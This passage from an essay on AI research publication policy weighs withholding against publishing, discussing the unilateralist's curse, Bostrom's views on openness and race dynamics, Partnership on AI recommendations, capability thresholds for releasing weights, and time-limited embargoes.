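Whether it is worth withholding 34 useful papers to stop one harmful result depends on the kind of harm. If the harmful results are mostly new tricks for writing spam, the 34 papers may well be worth more than stopping one such trick. But if a result could help someone start a pandemic, no realistic number of ordinary papers would make up for it. An average over both kinds of harm isn't much use, so a lab should first try to separate out the work that could be catastrophic.

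Some of withholding's advantage in the example also comes from its better reviewers, but a lab that publishes by default could use them too. Suppose it sends them the 30 results that look riskiest, including 4 of the 5 harmful ones, and publishes the other 70 without review. It then publishes 1.4 harmful results and about 94 harmless ones, which is fewer harmful and more harmless results than with the quick screen. Partnership on AI similarly suggests that labs clear low-risk work quickly and save careful review for the rest.

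### Waiting is reversible, up to a point

A lab that withholds something can still publish it later, but it can't undo a release. This favors withholding when the lab is unsure whether to publish, especially for model weights.

But waiting helps only if something changes in the meantime, such as the lab learning more about the risk or defenders preparing for it. In the example, the lab withholds 70 results a year without reviewing them, and if nobody ever goes back to them, it permanently gives up the benefits of publishing them. Withholding can also do harm that nobody can reverse. A student who needed the code graduates without it, and another team spends a year on an idea that the lab already knew would fail.

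Secrecy can also outlast its purpose. Nonlinear, an organization that helps start charitable projects, collected summaries of writing on dangerous information. One of the essays argues that secrecy works best as a rare, short-term measure, and that people keep it going too long because its benefits are easy to see while waste and bad decisions build up slowly. Nonlinear's summarizer was skeptical, because the essay had no examples and private companies keep their product development secret and still function. But companies learn from their sales when a product is bad, while a lab has no such test for its unpublished safety research.

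### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five labs independently discover the same dangerous training method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With *N* labs that each err with probability *p*, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even if no lab is greedy or reckless, because the most optimistic lab decides for everyone, and the more labs there are, the more likely it is that the most optimistic one is wrong.

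Their remedy is for each lab to become less willing to act alone, for example by demanding a larger expected benefit. In their model, the true value of an action and the error in each person's estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, that person should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1.

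The five labs could also decide by majority vote. At least three would then have to err before the method gets out, and the chance of that is under 1%. This assumes that their errors are independent, which is optimistic for labs whose staff read the same papers and move between the same companies. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 10% with or without a vote.

Connor Leahy kept his replica of GPT-2 private after talking to other researchers, which is roughly what Bostrom and his co-authors recommend. But the Brown team published theirs, and that one release was enough to make a replica available to everyone. It may well have been harmless, but the unilateralist's curse means that such releases will happen too often.

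The same arithmetic also counts against giving many people a veto. At Conjecture, any member of a private project can stop its publication. If five members each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paper, 41% of harmless papers stay private. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. A lab that adds an approval step after every scare may not notice how much harmless work it is withholding.

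*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the curse affects only people who act on their first impression. A lab's choice matters only if every other lab stays silent, and their silence suggests that they saw a problem. The post works out what perfectly rational labs would do if there were 15 of them, each judged correctly 75% of the time, good and bad papers were equally common, and publishing a bad paper was as harmful as withholding a good one. A lab that thought a paper was good would then publish it only about 15% of the time.

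By the post's formulas, perfectly rational labs that don't talk to one another release a bad paper 43% of the time, compared with 99% if every lab follows its first impression. But they also withhold 18% of good papers. A majority vote would misjudge either kind less than 2% of the time, so even perfectly rational labs do much better if they talk to one another.

Real labs would also struggle to interpret a competitor's silence. The competitor may have judged the method dangerous, may never have found it, or may be making money from it. When secrecy is profitable, a lab learns little about a method's danger from others' silence.

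Another critic, in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points to people who were right to defy the majority, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands. The critic argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a principle of conformity would add to it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scientists now win prizes for being first, so the pressure against independence may have weakened.

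In AI, the balance depends on the artifact. A company loses an advantage when it publishes its training procedure, so labs may already publish too few. But a developer short of computing power can gain customers by releasing weights, as Moonshot did. Several companies also have similar models, and only one of them has to release its weights for such a model to become public. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a bigger worry for weights than for training procedures.

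Labs can't vote on a secret method without telling one another what it is. It is also unclear who should have a vote. Three labs might agree to release something that would endanger millions of people who had no say. Bostrom and colleagues discuss including everyone affected but leave the question open.

### Openness and the race

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, also examined openness more broadly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He reached different conclusions for the near and distant future.

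In the near term, he thought almost any increase in openness would do good, since people can use a published algorithm at almost no cost. A general rule requiring openness might reduce investment, because a company can't charge for an idea that everyone has. But companies would still have some reasons to do research. Copying takes time, so the inventor gets a head start, and talented researchers like to work where they can publish. A company can also give away one product and sell another that complements it, which is roughly Moonshot's business.

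His long-term worry was the race to build AI far more capable than people. If every lab has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the leader has little room to slow down. Suppose a lab needs six more months to build and test its safety controls after the rest of the system works. If a less careful rival is only two months behind, the lab can't wait without giving up its lead. It would also lose its lead if its safe version ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

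This is the strongest argument for withholding training procedures, but it holds only if secrecy produces a long enough lead. After more than three years of publishing less, the leading American labs had public models only about three months ahead of the best open-weight one, so a six-month pause would have lasted about twice as long as their lead.

Bostrom also saw long-term benefits in openness. It makes a small group less likely to end up controlling the technology, and it lets outsiders help with safety, where he thought they would be especially useful. Developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, because they soon notice when it doesn't work.

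He therefore judged each kind of openness separately:

- **Safety methods:** share them, as long as this doesn't give away too much else.
- **Goals, plans and governance:** share them, since rivals who expect to benefit from one another's success have less reason to cut corners.
- **Current and expected capabilities:** mixed, because the information helps society prepare but may intensify the race.
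- **Science and code:** probably share them while dangerous AI is far off, and perhaps stop later.

Bostrom himself pointed out a drawback of the last suggestion. A lab that can stop sharing whenever it likes hasn't really promised to share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI and Meta have both praised openness and then withheld their best models, so competitors have good reason to discount the next such promise.

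### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Lipton made this argument about GPT-2, and Whittlestone and Ovadya gave the usual reply, that a delay can still give people time to build defenses. The argument also applies better to competitors than to criminals. A leading lab may soon discover a rival's method independently, but a fraudster may never think of it, however obvious it is to experts. Nonlinear's notes give the example of Tylenol, a painkiller sold in capsules. It had been possible to poison the capsules for years, but a wave of poisonings began only after the idea became public.

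A writer in the same collection suggests asking how powerful a piece of information is and how many people have it or soon will. If it is powerful and rare, keeping it secret can help. If it is powerful but already common, society has to control what people do with it instead. A lab should answer the second question with evidence, such as a rival's draft or a competing product, rather than assume that anyone could have done the work, especially if it describes that work as groundbreaking.

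### Secrecy as an excuse

Partnership on AI warns about companies that protect their intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility." A false safety warning does harm beyond the withheld work, because it makes people less likely to believe a lab that later reports a real danger.

A precaution can still be right when a lab has a commercial motive for it, but outsiders usually can't tell an honest precaution from an excuse. A workable rule therefore has to specify who decides, how people will find out about mistakes, and what stops a lab from using the rule for its own benefit.

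In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Several proposals have since addressed this question.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups.

*Individual researchers*

1. Report what a paper contributes and why, what its consequences might be, and how much computing it used.
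2. Make it normal to discuss the consequences of research with colleagues.

*Research leaders*

3. Review possible consequences early in a project.
4. Praise people who identify risks in their own or others' work.

*Conferences and journals*

5. Have peer reviewers judge whether authors have thought seriously about consequences.
6. Set up a separate review, with experts from several fields, to decide what to do about risky papers.

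This approach is to publish by default but screen for danger. According to the report, it is responsible to publish most research "as widely as possible." If a paper passes peer review but looks dangerous, a separate panel should first try to publish part of it, or restrict the code to people the panel has vetted.

The last two recommendations belong together because authors would leave out the worst risks if an honest list could get a paper rejected. Peer reviewers should therefore reward a thorough list, while a different group weighs the danger without relying only on what the authors wrote. That seems right, though authors may still leave out risks because they know both groups can read the list.

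The plan's main protection against self-serving secrecy is that people outside the lab make part of the decision. But a conference panel can review only what labs submit, so a company can avoid review by not submitting its training procedure. Papers that are submitted may already be online by the time the panel sees them. Partnership on AI also suggests that authors disclose any edits their employer demanded, but admits that this would be hard to enforce.

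The recommendations also don't include a way to count mistakes. A conference could check its panel by having a second panel judge a sample of the same papers without knowing the first panel's decisions. If the two often disagreed, the conference would know that its reviewers were unreliable before anyone was harmed.

### Publish safety, withhold capabilities

Anthropic, Conjecture and MIRI have withheld work that might speed up AI, while Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. Treating the two kinds of work differently requires a way to tell safety work from capabilities work.

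Much of the disagreement concerns *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a trained model. It may help people notice when a model is deceiving them, but understanding why a model works may also help people build a better one. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses Hungry Hungry Hippos, a model design that drew on interpretability research. A commenter there knew of other developers who had credited interpretability for an advance, but didn't know of any such advance that had contributed to a leading model.

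*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* takes a more positive view. It credits years of work on attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, with "numerous fundamental improvements." Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since this author's definition of interpretability includes informal analysis by people trying to improve their models. Even the skeptical commenter didn't conclude that researchers should publish everything. So few advances last that past cases are weak evidence, and a single lasting one could matter a great deal.

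The lab usually decides which category its own work falls into, and it can abuse that power. It can describe an embarrassing safety test as too dangerous to publish, or present a product improvement as safety research. It is also easier to discover that a safety paper was wrongly published than that one was wrongly withheld, because a rival that builds on a published paper may cite it, whereas an unpublished paper gets no citations.

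A lab could reduce both problems by deciding at the start of a project what it will publish, before it knows whether the results will be flattering. If it later changes its mind, it should have to explain why. Deciding at the start would also fit the Partnership on AI's advice to review projects early.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes four levels of disclosure for work that remains in doubt. A lab can publish everything, publish with redactions, or share the material with vetted researchers who try to repeat the result. At the most restricted level, the lab registers that it is withholding something and why, then releases the material once the risk has fallen or defenses exist. The strictest requirements apply only to claims that will inform decisions about deploying or governing AI, which keeps the burden on exploratory work low.

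### Capability thresholds

A lab can also publish weights by default below some level of danger and withhold them above it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release the weights of models that could create weapons of mass destruction, such as a model with expert knowledge of viruses. It also opposes any promise to release weights before testing them.

At the other end, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* proposes open weights as the baseline, with light documentation so that outsiders can audit the model. Public programs would pay to release everything, including data and code, when the purpose is scientific. The two proposals are compatible if governments or labs can agree on the threshold.

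Satellite-image models are probably far below any such threshold. For these, Corley and colleagues suggest that developers who intend others to reuse a model release its weights by the time the final paper is due, or name the specific constraint that prevents it. This would put even a mere preference for withholding the weights on record.

When a model is near the threshold, the result depends on who runs the tests. A developer that wants to release its weights has a reason to find the model just below the threshold, and one that would rather sell access has a reason to find it just above. An outside tester using a threshold announced before the tests would be a check on both.

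*Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites OpenAI's decision to delay its open-weight model for safety tests as a sign that testing before release is becoming normal. Such testing is useful only if the developer is prepared to act on a bad result.

### Embargoes that end

Under an embargo, a lab withholds a result by default until a set date, after which it has to justify any further delay. This keeps results from staying secret forever just because nobody got around to reviewing them.

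Partnership on AI distinguishes several ways to end a delay. A lab can announce a date for release or only for reconsidering, or it can wait for an event, such as a defense becoming ready or another group preparing to publish the same thing. A fixed release date suits a software flaw that the maker can patch in a known time. For advice on making a dangerous virus, a date for reconsidering is safer, because there may still be no defense when that date arrives.

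An embargo that ends automatically only delays the release of harmful results. In the worked example, the 70 unreviewed results include 3.5 harmful ones on average, all of which would eventually come out. A quick screen at the end of the embargo would still let through 1.4 of them on average.

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that governments require labs to release a smaller relative of each frontier model between one and three months after deploying it. The release would include the weights, a general description of the data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation. Researchers could then study something close to the frontier model without receiving the frontier model itself.

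Under this rule, the lab couldn't use secrecy as an excuse, but it could choose a small model that shows none of the large one's problems. Some of those problems may not occur in small models anyway. The training scripts could also reveal much of what the lab wanted to protect, so a regulator might need to let the lab redact parts of them.

Researchers who delay publication risk losing credit to someone who publishes first. Partnership on AI suggests that they publish a *cryptographic hash* of the paper, a short string computed from its text. Nobody can work out the paper from the hash, but when the paper appears, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published.

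Hashes could also help outsiders hold labs to account. If a lab posted a hash for every finished project, with a date for reconsidering its release, outsiders could count how many projects were never published. They couldn't tell whether the list was complete, so an auditor would need to check it against the lab's internal records. But even an incomplete list would be better than what outsiders have now.

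### Matching defaults to artifacts

These arguments favor different starting points for different artifacts:

| Artifact | Starting point | Reason to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test results and known failures | Publish | The details would work as instructions for an attack |
| Safety methods | Publish | The method would also make models much more capable |
| Code and data from ordinary research | Publish | Privacy, copyright or dangerous content |
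| Training procedure of a frontier model | Withhold until a set date | Others have already published it, or outsiders need it to check a safety claim |
| Weights below a danger threshold | Publish | New evidence that the tests missed something |
| Weights above the threshold | Withhold, with structured access | An outside reviewer finds that defenses are ready |

Training procedures are the hardest case. The main safety reason for withholding them is that publishing could intensify the race between labs, but it is uncertain how much of a lead secrecy gives. Setting a publication date would at least limit how long labs could keep them secret for commercial reasons. Bostrom's argument supports a longer delay if labs are close to building systems they can't control, and many forecasters now expect AI that can do the work of top AI researchers within a few years.

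Publishing one artifact can defeat the purpose of withholding another. If a lab withholds a model's weights but publishes its data, code and training procedure, a rich competitor can train a copy. Partnership on AI describes a lab that publishes the parts of its work it wrongly judges safe, and a student who uses them to reconstruct the rest. Someone therefore has to review all the artifacts together before the lab releases any of them. For the bug-finding model, the lab might publish its test scores and warn software makers immediately, but examples of its best attacks could teach another model to carry out similar ones.
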